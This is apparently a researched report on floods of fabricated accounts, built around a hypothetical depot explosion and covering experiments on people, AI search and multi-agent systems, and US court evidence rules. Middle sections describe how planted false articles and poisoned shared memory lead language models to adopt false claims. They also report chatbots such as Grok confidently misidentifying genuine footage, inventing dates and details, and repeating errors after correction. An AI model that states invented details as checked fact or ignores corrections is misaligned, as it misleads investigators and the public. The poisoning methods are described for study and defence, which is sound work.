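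Supporting a politician is also different from deciding what happened, because a voter may believe a story and forgive it. In their last experiment, Schiff and colleagues asked more clearly whether the politician had really made the remark. Among people who had read only the report, 44 per cent thought so, compared with 36 and 35 per cent of those who had also read one of the two denials. The earlier experiments, with vaguer questions, had found no significant effect on belief. An eight-point fall from a few sentences of denial is large enough to matter in a jury of twelve, but these reports were written, and written reports are easier to doubt than footage.

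The experiments provide weaker evidence that AI itself creates the advantage. In one of them, participants read a written report and then saw the politician's response, which was an apology, a plain denial or a claim that the story was misinformation. The misinformation claim earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology. It also earned slightly more than the plain denial, but that difference was not significant. Calling a story misinformation may therefore add little to a plain denial, which people could make before AI. None of the politicians backed up the denial with fabricated evidence, so the experiments do not measure how much sixty altered copies of a video would help a man who claims that the original is fake.

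Chesney and Citron feared that these tactics would erode trust more generally. Schiff and colleagues found that trust in the media was no lower after a politician's single false claim than when the politician stayed silent. But trust had little room to fall, since only 23 to 33 per cent of participants who had seen no denial said they trusted the media.

### Realistic fakes and general distrust

*Seeing Is Not Believing* (Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues, 2026) concludes that realistic AI videos disrupt people's confidence in authentic ones, a loss like the one Fallis described. One politician's denial did not have this effect on trust.

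Warnings about misinformation may add to this effect. Researchers showed about 6,100 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong posts that imitated fact-checks, tips for spotting false news or news coverage of misinformation. In the United States and Poland, most of the posts made people less likely to believe false claims, but also more sceptical of true ones. In Hong Kong, the effects were mostly too small to be statistically significant. Among the Americans, the effects had disappeared a week later. For a juror who hears the case months after the depot exploded, a warning given during the trial would therefore matter more than any they had read at the time.

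A fake aimed at one person can do lasting damage even after people see through it. PsyPost reports a 2021 experiment in which more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands watched either a genuine political speech or a manipulated one. In the American version, artificial audio made Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, appear to sympathise with the rioters who had entered the Capitol. The deepfakes harmed the politicians' reputations even when viewers realised that the videos were fake. If one of the manager's clips showed a named worker dropping a cigarette, his neighbours might still blame him after the clip was exposed. That would give the manager a reason to choose one targeted fake over many anonymous ones.

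Text can be as dangerous as video. EU DisinfoLab's *AI Disinfo Hub* summarises a 2026 report by the International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body, which reviewed 24 randomised trials with more than 33,000 participants. The report found that people now often judge false text written by AI more credible than truthful information, even as they get better at spotting fake images. It also warned that chatbots seem to persuade people more than the fixed passages used in most of the trials, so the trials may understate the danger.

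An experiment described by EU DisinfoLab resembles the problem of a forged witness statement. Researchers took real questions and answers from *Question Time*, a British television debate, and asked the language model GPT-4 to answer in the name of each panellist. Nearly 1,000 people, chosen to represent the British public, rated the imitations as more authentic, relevant and coherent than the panellists' real answers. This may be because genuine speech is often hesitant and incomplete. About half of the invented answers did not match the real ones. A fabricated statement from the depot's guard could therefore seem more truthful than the neighbour's halting account of what she saw. Intelligence services once made a similar mistake when they accepted planted documents and dismissed genuine ones.

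People can use AI to help judge such stories, but relying on it may weaken their own ability to do so. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab followed people for a month as they discussed news claims with a chatbot. According to EU DisinfoLab, the conversations immediately improved the accuracy of their fact-checking by 21 per cent. By the fourth week, when they worked without the chatbot, they were 15.3 per cent worse at spotting false information than at the start, mainly because they missed more fabricated items.

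## Can AI systems find the true account among many false ones?

People already ask chatbots to verify claims and footage from wars. DFRLab analysed 130,000 posts that Grok wrote about the 12-day conflict between Israel and Iran in June 2025. About a third answered such requests, according to Euronews (2025). Investigators use similar systems to search, sort and summarise evidence, so these systems may process a flood of fakes before a person sees it.

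These systems run on large language models, which generate text from patterns in their training data and from any documents supplied with a question. If a detective asks one what caused the explosion at the depot, the system searches for relevant items, selects some or shortens them to extracts, passes these to the model, and returns an answer. Fake accounts can cause a failure at each of these steps.

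During the search, the sixty fakes can push the neighbour's video out of the results. If the system ranks the 61 items no better than chance and takes the top ten, it includes her video about 16 per cent of the time. If it takes the top three, it includes her video about 5 per cent of the time. A single drone clip can't crowd her video out in this way. When the system makes extracts, it may drop the details that show two accounts conflict. It also reads less reliably as the number of accounts grows. Even a model that has read everything may confidently name one cause when it should have reported a dispute.

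### One false account and nothing against it

A single fake greatly lowers a model's accuracy when the model has no other information on the point. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one relevant false passage lowered accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points for every model and task. Style hardly mattered, and a plain false statement did about as much harm as a rhetorical one. False passages about something else mostly had little effect. A forged witness statement would therefore need to address the question to mislead such a model, but it would not need to be eloquent.

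Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, tested how the number of fabricated articles affected a model's acceptance of false claims. They invented 540 false claims, such as that a pop group had gained a member who does not exist, and built a small simulated web of genuine background pages. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, ten search results for each claim and replaced more and more of them with fabricated articles that supported it. The model accepted about 4 per cent of the claims without any documents, 88.1 per cent when one of the ten results was fabricated, and at least 98 per cent when five or more were.

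The first fake article accounted for most of the effect, and the next four added about ten points. But all the fabricated articles supported the same claim, and the genuine pages did not mention the invented person or product. The experiment therefore did not test fakes that contradict one another or compete with a true account.

The researchers also ran a longer test on ten models. Groups of six agents searched the web, exchanged messages and published articles over ten rounds. Agents are AI systems that carry out several steps without a person directing each one. One agent in each group was told to promote the false claim. On average, the other agents accepted 35 per cent of the false claims when they ran on Claude Sonnet 5, 40 per cent on Claude Opus 5, 50 per cent on GPT-5.5 and 94.5 per cent on Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B accepted more than the smaller Qwen3-8B, so larger models did not always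 resist better.

The quality of the false articles seemed to matter for some models. When Qwen3-8B wrote them, Claude Opus 5 accepted 10 per cent of a sample of 100 claims, compared with 47 per cent of the full set when Opus wrote them. But Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model, accepted more claims when Qwen wrote the articles than when Opus did. A depot manager with a cheap text generator might therefore fool some of the systems that investigators use but not others.

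Each agent in these experiments searched with the disputed claim as its query. People may do much the same when they ask a chatbot whether lightning struck the depot. The search would then return mainly lightning stories, while someone who asked about a drone would get drone stories. Each person could therefore see a few fakes that agree with each other and miss the ones that contradict them. Yu and colleagues did not test rival stories about one event, so this is an inference from how their search worked.

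### When the true account is there too

A system may find the true account of what happened at the depot. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how much finding it helps. Six agents read invented sources over six rounds and wrote statements into a shared memory. Another model, which could see only that memory, then answered a question. The researchers ran the test with Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5, and pooled the results.

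| False statements in the memory | True statement also there | Questions asked | Answers that gave the false version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 553 | 98% |
| 3 or more | No | 57 | 89% |
| 1 | Yes | 160 | 15% |
| 2 | Yes | 8 | 0% |
| 3 or more | Yes | 24 | 42% |

A single competing true statement lowered the share of false answers from 98 to 15 per cent. This is the most encouraging result in these experiments for the neighbour's video, but the 15 per cent leaves out 46 answers that gave both versions. Counting those, the false version appeared in 60 per cent of the answers from Qwen and 16 per cent of those from Claude Opus 5. In all these cases, an authoritative source also confirmed the true statement two rounds after the conflict arose, an advantage the neighbour lacks.

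With three or more false statements, the share rose to 42 per cent, but that is only ten answers out of 24. Even if the answers were independent, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 61 per cent. The false statements in the memory also repeated one false value. If the rise is real, it shows that coordinated fakes gain strength from repetition, as they do in the counting model, but it would not be direct evidence about sixty stories that differ.

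*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) supports that reading. Language models in its tests preferred information from a credible source unless a claim from a less credible source appeared more than once. This happened even when both copies came from the same source, and repetition had a stronger effect when neither claim had a named source. Instructions to consider credibility and repetition weakened the effect but did not remove it. A flood of conflicting accounts lacks this advantage because each story appears only once or twice. The manager's altered copies of the neighbour's video might help the neighbour if the model treats them as repetitions of what she filmed.

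Boots (2026), in *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, found that spreading a false claim across more publishers made AI agents almost no more likely to accept it. Agents running on Qwen3-4B prepared briefings from reports that all rested on one unsupported claim. They wrongly described the claim as verified in 78.3 per cent of cases when several publishers carried the reports and in 75.0 per cent when one publisher did, a difference that chance could explain. The agents saw three reports in both versions, so the experiment tested the effect of more publisher names, not more repetition. The high error rate with one publisher also left little room for it to rise. The reports agreed with each other, so the experiment did not test conflicting accounts.

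A true account can lose even when it isn't outnumbered. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), groups of agents had to work out a fact from what each of them knew. The key witness gave false testimony and a second witness gave the correct answer. The agents adopted the false testimony in 70.7 per cent of cases and the correct answer in 25.4 per cent. The false account also spread faster. Of the agents that had met only the true account in the first round, 83 per cent had also picked up the false one by the second, compared with 38 per cent of agents that started with the false account and picked up the true one. The experiment resembles a case with a single convincing fake from a trusted source, such as a forged statement by the depot's guard that contradicts the neighbour's video.

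### Contradictions that never reach the answer

Only a few experiments have given models sources that disagree with each other. In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) asked agents factual questions and supplied either two passages that agreed with the correct answer or two with contradictory answers. Every agent tested this way was more than 30 points less accurate with the contradictory passages. Accuracy fell from 58 to 3 per cent for an agent running on GPT-5, and from 65 to 4 per cent for one on Qwen3.5-9B. Responses counted as right only if they matched the reference answer, so the scoring may have failed some that sensibly mentioned both answers.

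The agents often noticed a conflict and then lost track of it. They discussed the conflicting answers most in the first tenth of a run, and several then gave a wrong final answer without expressing doubt. When the researchers told them to be more open about uncertainty, the agents often admitted it more but got fewer answers right. A system that flags disputes and leaves the decision to a person may still be more useful to an investigator. But a flood of conflicting fakes would make such a system flag almost everything, which would help a manager who wants the investigation to reach no finding.

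Models also tend to pick a side when the disagreement is genuine. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B web pages that disagreed about 100 contentious questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design. They split each answer into claims and checked each claim against each page. For about half of the claims, some pages supported the claim and others contradicted it. Telling the models to write a balanced answer changed that share by less than two percentage points in either direction. None of the pages were forged, so the finding concerns how models report disagreement, whatever its cause.

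Models were much better at spotting a contradiction when that was the whole task. Gemini 3.5 Flash compared claims with documents one at a time and correctly judged whether they conflicted in 93 per cent of 2,293 examples. The depot's 61 accounts form 1,830 pairs. A person spending a minute on each pair would need about 30 hours to compare them all, but a model could do it quickly. The result would be a reliable list of which accounts cannot be true together, though it would not show which one is true.

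Ordinary investigative work does not consist of such neat pairs. *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used 11 due diligence tasks, in which an agent reads a company's files and reports anything a buyer should worry about. The researchers planted 73 contradictions by changing a number in some documents but not in others. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 under three arrangements with similar budgets: one agent did everything, a lead agent could choose to hand work to others, or a lead agent had to hand over all the reading.

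| Arrangement | Agents read both numbers | Both numbers reached the lead agent | Report flagged the contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 50.2% | 50.2% | 16.2% |
| Handing over work allowed | 62.8% | 54.8% | 24.2% |
| Handing over reading required | 68.7% | 24.4% | 13.2% |

More workers found more of the evidence, but their summaries left much of it out. When one worker read both conflicting numbers, 34 per cent of the contradictions were flagged in the report, compared with 10 per cent when two workers read one number each. A lone agent also missed most of the contradictions in the text it had read. In the depot case, one worker might read the neighbour's statement about smoke from the pump house while another reads a maintenance log that records a normal temperature. If their summaries omit these details, the lead agent may never learn that the two records conflict.

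Each contradiction in that study was a single pair of numbers, which is very different from sixty rival stories. A flood might be easier to notice because it contains so many contradictions. But it could also hide the one that matters, between the pump and everything else, among hundreds of others between fake accounts.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) describes a test set closer to the depot question. It varies how many documents support each answer and adds misinformation, but never more than two false documents per question. A direct test could put one true account and nine false ones in ten search results, with the false accounts either all telling the same story or all telling different ones. The experiments on repetition suggest that nine matching false accounts would produce more wrong answers. The experiments on conflict suggest that nine different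 ones would also lower accuracy, but they are little help in estimating how often the model would say it could not tell which account was true.

### Too much to read

The size of a flood may matter whether or not its stories agree. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), a language model searched documents for absurd phrases that the researchers had planted, such as "dolphin choir". Given a large batch, it reported only 4 of the 144 planted phrases. It also invented others, including a "quantum-powered toaster", and supplied page numbers, quotations and reasons for them in the correct format. Nothing in the output showed which findings were real.

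Phrases like these are easier to check than a claim about smoke, since a text search would expose the mistake. An investigator who receives a summary of several thousand posts about an explosion cannot check it this way, and an invented detail could enter the file as one more account of the event. A model can probably read sixty short items properly, especially if the investigators divide them into small batches. The danger is greater for campaigns that send tens of thousands of messages, as Operation Overload did.

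### Filters and corrections

One defence is to let a system record a claim only if two independent sources support it. Li and colleagues tested several rules of this kind on shared memory. The rules blocked word-for-word copies of a false claim but admitted most reworded ones, and the model using the memory then gave the false version in 65 to 72 per cent of those cases. They also admitted only 5 to 13 per cent of the true claims the agents proposed, compared with 12 to 31 per cent of the false ones. At the depot, such a rule would reject the neighbour's video, which has no second source, and could accept a drone story that the manager had written twice in different words.

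Another rule admitted only claims from official sources. It kept false answers to between 6 and 9 per cent overall, but the figure was 70 per cent in cases where the researchers labelled a reworded copy of a false claim as an official record. Even a version of the two-source rule with perfect knowledge of which sources had copied from which still admitted false claims that had independent support. That knowledge would be more useful at the depot, because the manager wrote all the fakes himself.

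Corrections helped more than general warnings. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, acceptance of the false claims barely changed after the agent promoting them went silent, because its articles stayed online. Telling the other agents to think independently and judge the evidence lowered acceptance only from 84 to 80 per cent. Adding articles that refuted a specific claim lowered it to 57 per cent, and sending the correction to every agent lowered it to 28 per cent. Boots found that a correction works better if it also names the later reports that relied on the false one. Agents then repaired 36 of 63 faulty reports, compared with 16 of 63 when the correction did not name them.

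Each of these corrections dealt with one false claim. Coordinated fakes about a drone would need one correction, while the manager's sixty stories might need dozens. Announcing that the pump caused the explosion would rebut all of them at once, but investigators can do that only after they have determined the cause.

### Checking genuine footage

The experiments above used text, but the most important evidence at the depot is a video. Chatbots have misjudged genuine footage even when no forgeries were involved. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ describes a case similar to the depot, in which users asked Grok in March 2026 about a video of burning oil depots in Tehran, and it replied that the video showed a 2017 wildfire in California. Grok repeated its answer after users supplied footage of the California fire for comparison and an executive at X told it to take account of a Community Note.

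The British fact-checking charity Full Fact reports in *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) that Grok said a genuine video of a Scottish fire was from Israel and insisted that a real photograph of the same fire was AI-generated. Factnameh's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation* describes a case from the Iran war in which Grok said that real pictures from Minab came from Jakarta, then gave other users a different explanation of the same pictures.

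Such answers can add to a flood of false accounts. When Full Fact asked several chatbots about the Glasgow video, Grok said it showed an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT said it came from an Israeli outlet's report of a residential fire in October 2024, and gave a date and a street name. A Gemini model also dated it to October 2024. The chatbots had no stake in the fire, yet they produced conflicting false accounts of it, some with details that make a claim look checked.

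The charity began these tests in February 2026, asking Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT about claims that it was about to debunk. It recorded 39 major errors in five months. It did not publish the number of correct answers, so an error rate can't be calculated. It also asked only about claims that had already misled people. Google replied that the charity had used outdated models through a developer channel, and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims. OpenAI objected that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the images or videos. A detective who uploads the original file to a current model might get better answers.

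Genuine news can also make a fake look real. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes an AI-generated video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv. Grok repeatedly responded that the video appeared to be real, citing reports from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. Those reports were accurate, but they did not show that the video was real. A drone clip from the depot would gain the same kind of support from every true report that the depot had exploded.

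Corrections did not always prevent errors here either. For another fake video in the same study, Grok cited a Community Note 67 times when saying the video was not authentic, but in other replies it still said the footage appeared to be real. After Full Fact published its articles, all the chatbots that had made errors about a fake picture of a broken aircraft window changed their answers. But Gemini 3.1 Pro still described genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated.

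## How do courts deal with many disputed exhibits?

In court, somebody usually has to vouch for a video before anyone relies on it. The Federal Rules of Evidence govern trials in US federal courts and serve as a model for the states. They contain no special rule for AI fakes, so judges use the rules they have long applied to forged letters and signatures. Those rules suit a dispute about one video better than a dispute about twenty. To see why, suppose the depot is in the United States and federal prosecutors have charged the manager over the four deaths.

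### One disputed video

Authentication means showing a court that an item is what the party offering it says it is. Rule 901 sets a low threshold for this. According to the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), a party needs only enough evidence to support a finding that the item is genuine. Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York, chairs the committee, which drafts changes to the rules.

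Rule 104 divides decisions about evidence between judge and jury. The judge decides most questions of admissibility, such as whether an expert's method is reliable, and must find it more likely than not that the requirement is met. For authenticity, the judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find the item genuine, and the jury then decides whether it is. A judge who thinks a video is probably fake may therefore still have to let the jury see it.

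The neighbour could meet this test by testifying that she filmed the smoke from her kitchen window. The manager could probably meet it too if he found a witness to say that the drone clip came from the camera across the road. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's proposals, told its May 2026 meeting that a witness who recognises the people in a video can be enough, even if the other side has credible evidence that the video is a deepfake.

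In *Burnley v. Valentin* (2026), a Virginia case that Capra collected for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the defendant claimed that a recorded phone call was a deepfake. The judge held a hearing and accepted the recording because a witness who knew the defendant's voice identified it. Capra objected that a good fake would fool such a witness.

Rule 403 also lets judges exclude evidence if the danger of confusing the jury, unfairly prejudicing it or wasting time substantially outweighs the evidence's value. The rule is unlikely to keep out a short clip that appears to show the cause of the explosion. Once the jury has seen the clip, the prosecution can still call witnesses to say that it is fake, and jurors can give it as little weight as they like.

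### Twenty disputed videos

Suppose the manager's lawyer offers twenty clips, each showing a different cause and supported by a witness. Judges apply Rule 901 to each item separately, so all twenty could pass, although at most one can be genuine. This is a reading of the rules, not a report of what judges have done, because the disputes in the committee's papers involve only one or a few recordings.

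Rule 403 gives the judge more control here. A jury could easily lose track of which witness supported which story, so the judge could limit the defence to a few clips. The judge would have to be careful, because the US Constitution protects a defendant's right to present a defence. The limit might also do little to help the prosecution, because in the mock-jury experiment the second and third alternative suspects added little to the effect of the first.

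The limit would at least save time. In *DeMissie v. Ford* (2026), a man who had sued a casino after a scuffle with its security staff claimed that deepfake speech had been added to the footage, and pointed to a 2.44-second jolt. The judge watched the footage and considered a statement from a police systems administrator and a forensic analyst's report before rejecting the claim. If each such dispute took half a day, twenty would take two working weeks.

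The manager could show jurors the whole collection of clips to suggest that nobody can trust a video of the explosion, even if they don't believe any of the clips. Judges can already stop arguments of this kind, and Furman cites two cases. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeal court agreed that a defendant should not be allowed to show jurors how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to his case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a federal judge in New York overturned a judgment for the defendant after its lawyer told jurors, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

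The manager's altered copies of the neighbour's video are directly connected to the case. His lawyer could ask the jury which version is the original, and a judge would find that question harder to exclude than a general lesson about fakes.

### The draft rule on deepfakes

The committee has been studying AI evidence since 2023 and has drafted a new Rule 901(c). Under the draft, a party that calls an item an AI fake must first produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that somebody used generative AI to fabricate all or part of it. Saying that it might be a deepfake is not enough. If the challenger succeeds, the party offering the item must persuade the judge that it is more likely than not genuine, or the jury will not see it. Challengers would normally have to give notice before the trial.

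The second step would give judges a decision that they now leave to juries. In its explanatory note, the committee justifies this on the grounds that anyone can now easily make a deepfake and that jurors find deepfakes harder to spot. It adds that testimony from a witness who recognises what a recording shows would not normally meet the higher standard.

This change would matter more for a flood than for a single fake. If two videos cannot both be genuine, at most one can be more than 50 per cent likely to be genuine. If prosecutors successfully challenged all twenty clips, the judge could admit at most one.

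The same arithmetic could lead a judge to exclude the neighbour's video. When it had twenty equally convincing rivals, its probability of being genuine was 1 in 21, and a judge with no other evidence would exclude all 21. The manager never needed his twenty clips, so this would hurt only the prosecution, which would lose its only recording. The neighbour's testimony and an examination of her phone should prevent the exclusion, but neither would be available for an anonymous video of the same smoke.

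To challenge her video, the manager would need some evidence that it is fake, and his own flood of videos might provide it. If 21 videos contradict one another, at least 20 are false, and his lawyer could argue that a reasonable person would doubt any one of them. The draft does not settle whether this would be enough. Capra's examples of suitable evidence concerned the item itself, such as which device it came from or where it was stored among other files. A judge who required that kind of evidence would reject the lawyer's argument.

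Committee members disagreed about how hard the first step would be. Furman thought a defendant might manage it with a sworn statement that he was not the person in the video. Elizabeth Shapiro of the US Justice Department asked how anyone could produce evidence of a fake that nobody can detect.

Even without such a rule, New York's highest court has already made videos harder to authenticate. In *Matter of M.S.* (February 2026), a family court case, it held 4–3 that videos appearing to show an adult abusing a child had not been properly authenticated. The majority gave little weight to the furniture in the videos matching the real room, because forgers build fakes from real details. It also noted that a person with technical skill had had custody of the videos. The dissenting judges objected that no one had produced evidence of fakery. By the majority's reasoning, prosecutors could not authenticate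 the neighbour's video just by showing that its fence and tanks match the depot's.

The draft covers only generative AI, so old footage with a new caption, like some of the posts about the missing airman, would still come under the ordinary rule. If a flood mixed both kinds, a judge might have to decide how each clip was made before knowing which rule to apply.

A separate draft, Rule 707, covers AI output that a party openly presents as AI output. If the police used a model to sort the sixty accounts and wanted to show its conclusions to the jury without an expert witness, they would normally still need an expert to explain to the judge how the system had reliably reached them.

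### What 931 judges reported

The committee wanted to know how often judges face these disputes, so the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, surveyed them in January 2026. It received replies from 931 judges, or 45 per cent. Only 15 had seen a litigant challenge a video, photograph or recording as a deepfake. In 2024 and 2025, ten of them had seen one challenge, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four, for a total of 24 to 28. Most of the 15 had seen such challenges only in civil cases.

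Four judges gave enough detail for the researchers to find the court records. In one case, the expert's report on the alleged fake arrived too late for the judge to consider it. Another was really a dispute about a zoomed-in clip. The third was the Texas case described below. In the fourth, the researchers found no record of an evidence dispute in the file, so the parties may have settled the matter orally.

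The survey is good evidence that federal judges seldom hear the word "deepfake" from litigants, but weak evidence of how many fakes reach them, because judges cannot report fakes that nobody questioned. It also left out written documents and state courts, where Furman thought the problem might appear first, for instance in family cases. More than half the judges did not reply. Erica Yew, a California judge, told NBC News that she knew of no place for courts to record such incidents and that she thought fake evidence was much more common than public reports suggest.

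The survey also had no question about whether several disputed items concerned the same event, so its results cannot distinguish a flood from unrelated disputes. It also misses successful floods. If the manager's sixty stories leave the police unable to say why the depot exploded, prosecutors charge nobody, and no judge has a case to report.

### Should the committee wait?

The low number was one reason the committee decided in May 2026 not to publish Rule 901(c) for public comment. Some members also argued that judges have always dealt with forgeries and that presenting a fake is already a crime. Shapiro feared that a special rule would encourage parties to make unfounded deepfake claims, which would delay trials and force the government to hire experts routinely. She added that detectors might perform very differently against generators in two years.

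*State v. Amyda* (2026) supports the view that judges can manage with the existing rules. An Iowa man on trial for sexual abuse argued that a video of the abuse might be a deepfake, but he offered no evidence. The state's court of appeals called the theory speculative and found no error in admitting the video. Capra conceded that the draft rule would have produced the same result. But the court also considered fakery a question for the jury, and the defendant told jurors, still without evidence, that the video was fake. The draft's note reminds judges that they can stop such arguments.

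The legal scholar Edward Cheng offers a broader reason to leave the rules alone. If fakes become cheap and common, he argues, jurors will learn to trust a video only as much as the witness who presents it. Capra replied that deepfakes could fool many jurors before they learned this, and that general distrust would extend to genuine videos as well as fakes. Cheng's argument is stronger for a flood of anonymous clips, which have no trustworthy witness, than for one good fake that a respectable witness believes is genuine.

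Supporters of the rule pointed out how slowly the committee works. Furman said even a rule published in the summer of 2026 could not take effect before 1 December 2028. Rene Valladares, the federal public defender on the committee, wanted to publish the rule straight away. The committee chose to hear from technical experts and lawyers first, which Furman accepted would delay the rule by another year.

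LexVisio's *federal rules committee still reviewing ai expert witnesses* (2026) gives 15 October 2026 as the date of the conference on the draft rules. The conference was meant partly to consider whether either rule was needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. On 16 October, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Meta had warned that deepfakes could pose a challenge to US courts. Even so, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid concerns about the burden on lawyers and the difficulty of defining AI. Rule 901(c) remains a draft with no legal force.

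Canada has chosen guidance over new rules. The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees federally appointed judges, published its guidance on digital evidence that may be AI-made on 20 October 2026. Mach (2026), in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*, reports that the guidance includes checklists for three situations: when a party admits using AI, when a party does not, and when AI has affected the evidence indirectly.

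The guidance is not binding and relies on existing tools such as cross-examination and chain of custody, the record of who has held an item. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) explains that the guidance warns judges against both accepting fakes and dismissing genuine recordings because fakes exist. It cites *R. v. Medow* (2025), in which an Ontario judge accepted that deepfake technology was improving but rejected unsupported claims that somebody had manipulated police body-camera footage. This advice would help a judge with the neighbour's video, but less so if the manager backed up his claim with altered copies.

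### What limits floods in court

Submitting many fakes to a court is harder than posting them online. A named party has to offer each exhibit, usually with a witness who testifies under oath. The manager might need several people willing to risk prosecution for perjury, and their stories would contradict one another. Lawyers are not allowed to offer a clip they know is fake, and somebody has to pay the experts when the other side objects.

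Each extra fake also gives investigators another chance to find its author. If each one independently had a 5 per cent chance of leading them to the manager, twenty fakes would carry a 64 per cent risk and sixty a 95 per cent risk. Fakes by one person probably share the same mistakes and precautions, so the true risk would grow more slowly. If investigators traced the fakes to him, prosecutors could use the fabrication as evidence that he knew he was guilty.

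Judges can also punish a party for a fake without examining everything else that party has filed. In *Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield* (2025), a California housing dispute, the plaintiffs submitted two videos of a supposed witness. Judge Victoria Kolakowski compared them with a genuine recording of the same person and noticed that the submitted footage had a flat voice and lips that did not match the words. File data showed that an iPhone 6 had recorded one of the videos, but the plaintiffs' explanation required a much newer phone. She concluded that the videos were deepfakes and dismissed the whole case.

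The judge still suspected some of the plaintiffs' other evidence but wrote that the court lacked the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to test it. Since the plaintiffs had submitted all the suspect evidence, dismissing their case made further tests unnecessary. A judge could not deal with the flood of depot clips this way, because nobody would know who had posted most of them, and a criminal court cannot punish a defendant's forgery by declaring him guilty of the original charge.

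A Texas case shows that punishment for fake evidence can come after the evidence has done harm. A confidential informant gave the US government fabricated audio or video, which led it to indict an innocent person. Prosecutors later dropped the case without explanation. The fabrication became known in court only in January 2026, when a judge sentenced the informant, who had pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice. Rule-makers learned of the case from one judge's survey response. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that nobody has established whether the informant used generative AI, and that nothing in the public record indicates that a forensic examination exposed the fake.

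The informant succeeded before a grand jury, where the accused had no chance to object and an indictment requires only probable cause, a much lower standard than proof at trial. Scott Schlegel, an appeal judge in Louisiana, worries about the same weakness in restraining orders. He told NBC News that a person with recordings of his voice could clone it, take a fake threatening message to any courthouse and get an order against him. In these one-sided proceedings, a single convincing fake is more dangerous than many contradictory ones, which would only make the official suspicious.

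Anonymous videos can also affect a trial even if nobody offers them as exhibits. The police would collect the manager's sixty videos, and prosecutors must give the defence any evidence that could help it. His lawyer, who would not need to know who made them, could ask the lead detective how many showed another cause and how many the police had fully checked. If the police had fully checked 57, the lawyer could concentrate on the other three. No witness would have to swear that the videos were genuine, and Rule 901(c) would not apply because nobody would be offering them as genuine.

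### When doubt is enough

This tactic suits a defendant because he doesn't have to prove anything. Suppose the genuine evidence leads jurors to think there is a 98 per cent chance that the pump caused the explosion and a 1 per cent chance that the drone story is true. The thresholds for proof are still 95 per cent in a criminal court and 50 per cent in a civil one. The table gives the combined likelihood ratio that the manager's fakes would need to change the result.

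| What the manager wants | Criminal standard | Civil standard |
|---|---|---|
| No finding that the pump caused the explosion | About 2.6 | 49 |
| A finding that a drone caused it | About 1,900 | 99 |

In a criminal trial, the defendant needs only the top row. Evidence a little less than three times as probable if the pump story is false as if it is true would lower the jurors' confidence in the story to 95 per cent, and with anything stronger they would acquit him. He would need far more persuasive fakes to convince them that a drone did it.

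The families of the dead workers could sue the company under the civil standard of proof, and the same weak fakes would then fail. If the company claimed on an insurance policy that covered sabotage, it would normally have to prove the sabotage. A flood of conflicting stories would be useless for that, and the manager would need one convincing fake or several coordinated ones. The more useful method therefore depends on who has to prove the case. The Texas informant wanted the government to charge somebody, and his fabricated evidence implicated one person. The defendant in *Amyda* tried to create doubt without any fabricated evidence.

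These figures are based on the assumption that jurors respond only to the strength of the evidence. Jellema's test requires good grounds to suspect a missing explanation, so the fabricated clips would not justify doubt. But an incomplete investigation might, and the flood of clips can cause one by using up the time the police needed to examine the pump. The manager's lawyer could then truthfully tell the jury that the police had not ruled everything out, even though the manager was the reason they hadn't.

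Prosecutors can answer this by ruling out whole types of explanation, as the weather record could rule out lightning. This also covers stories the manager has not yet invented. Dutch judges rejected the rival explanations for the downing of flight MH17 after comparing them with other evidence. If these checks left only a fault inside the pump house, the jury could convict even though the police never finished examining the sixty clips.

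## How does corroboration pick out the true account?

To rule out lightning at the depot, the police need a weather record that the manager had no chance to alter. Open-source investigators apply the same kind of test to pictures and posts. However real a clip looks, they work out what else should exist if it were genuine, then look for it in sources the clip's author could not have tampered with. Their standard guide is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, which the UN's human rights office (OHCHR) wrote with the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley.

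### The steps of a check

OHCHR divides an investigation into six phases: searching, a quick assessment of what to keep, collection, preservation, verification and analysis. Investigators usually repeat this cycle several times, because findings lead to new searches.

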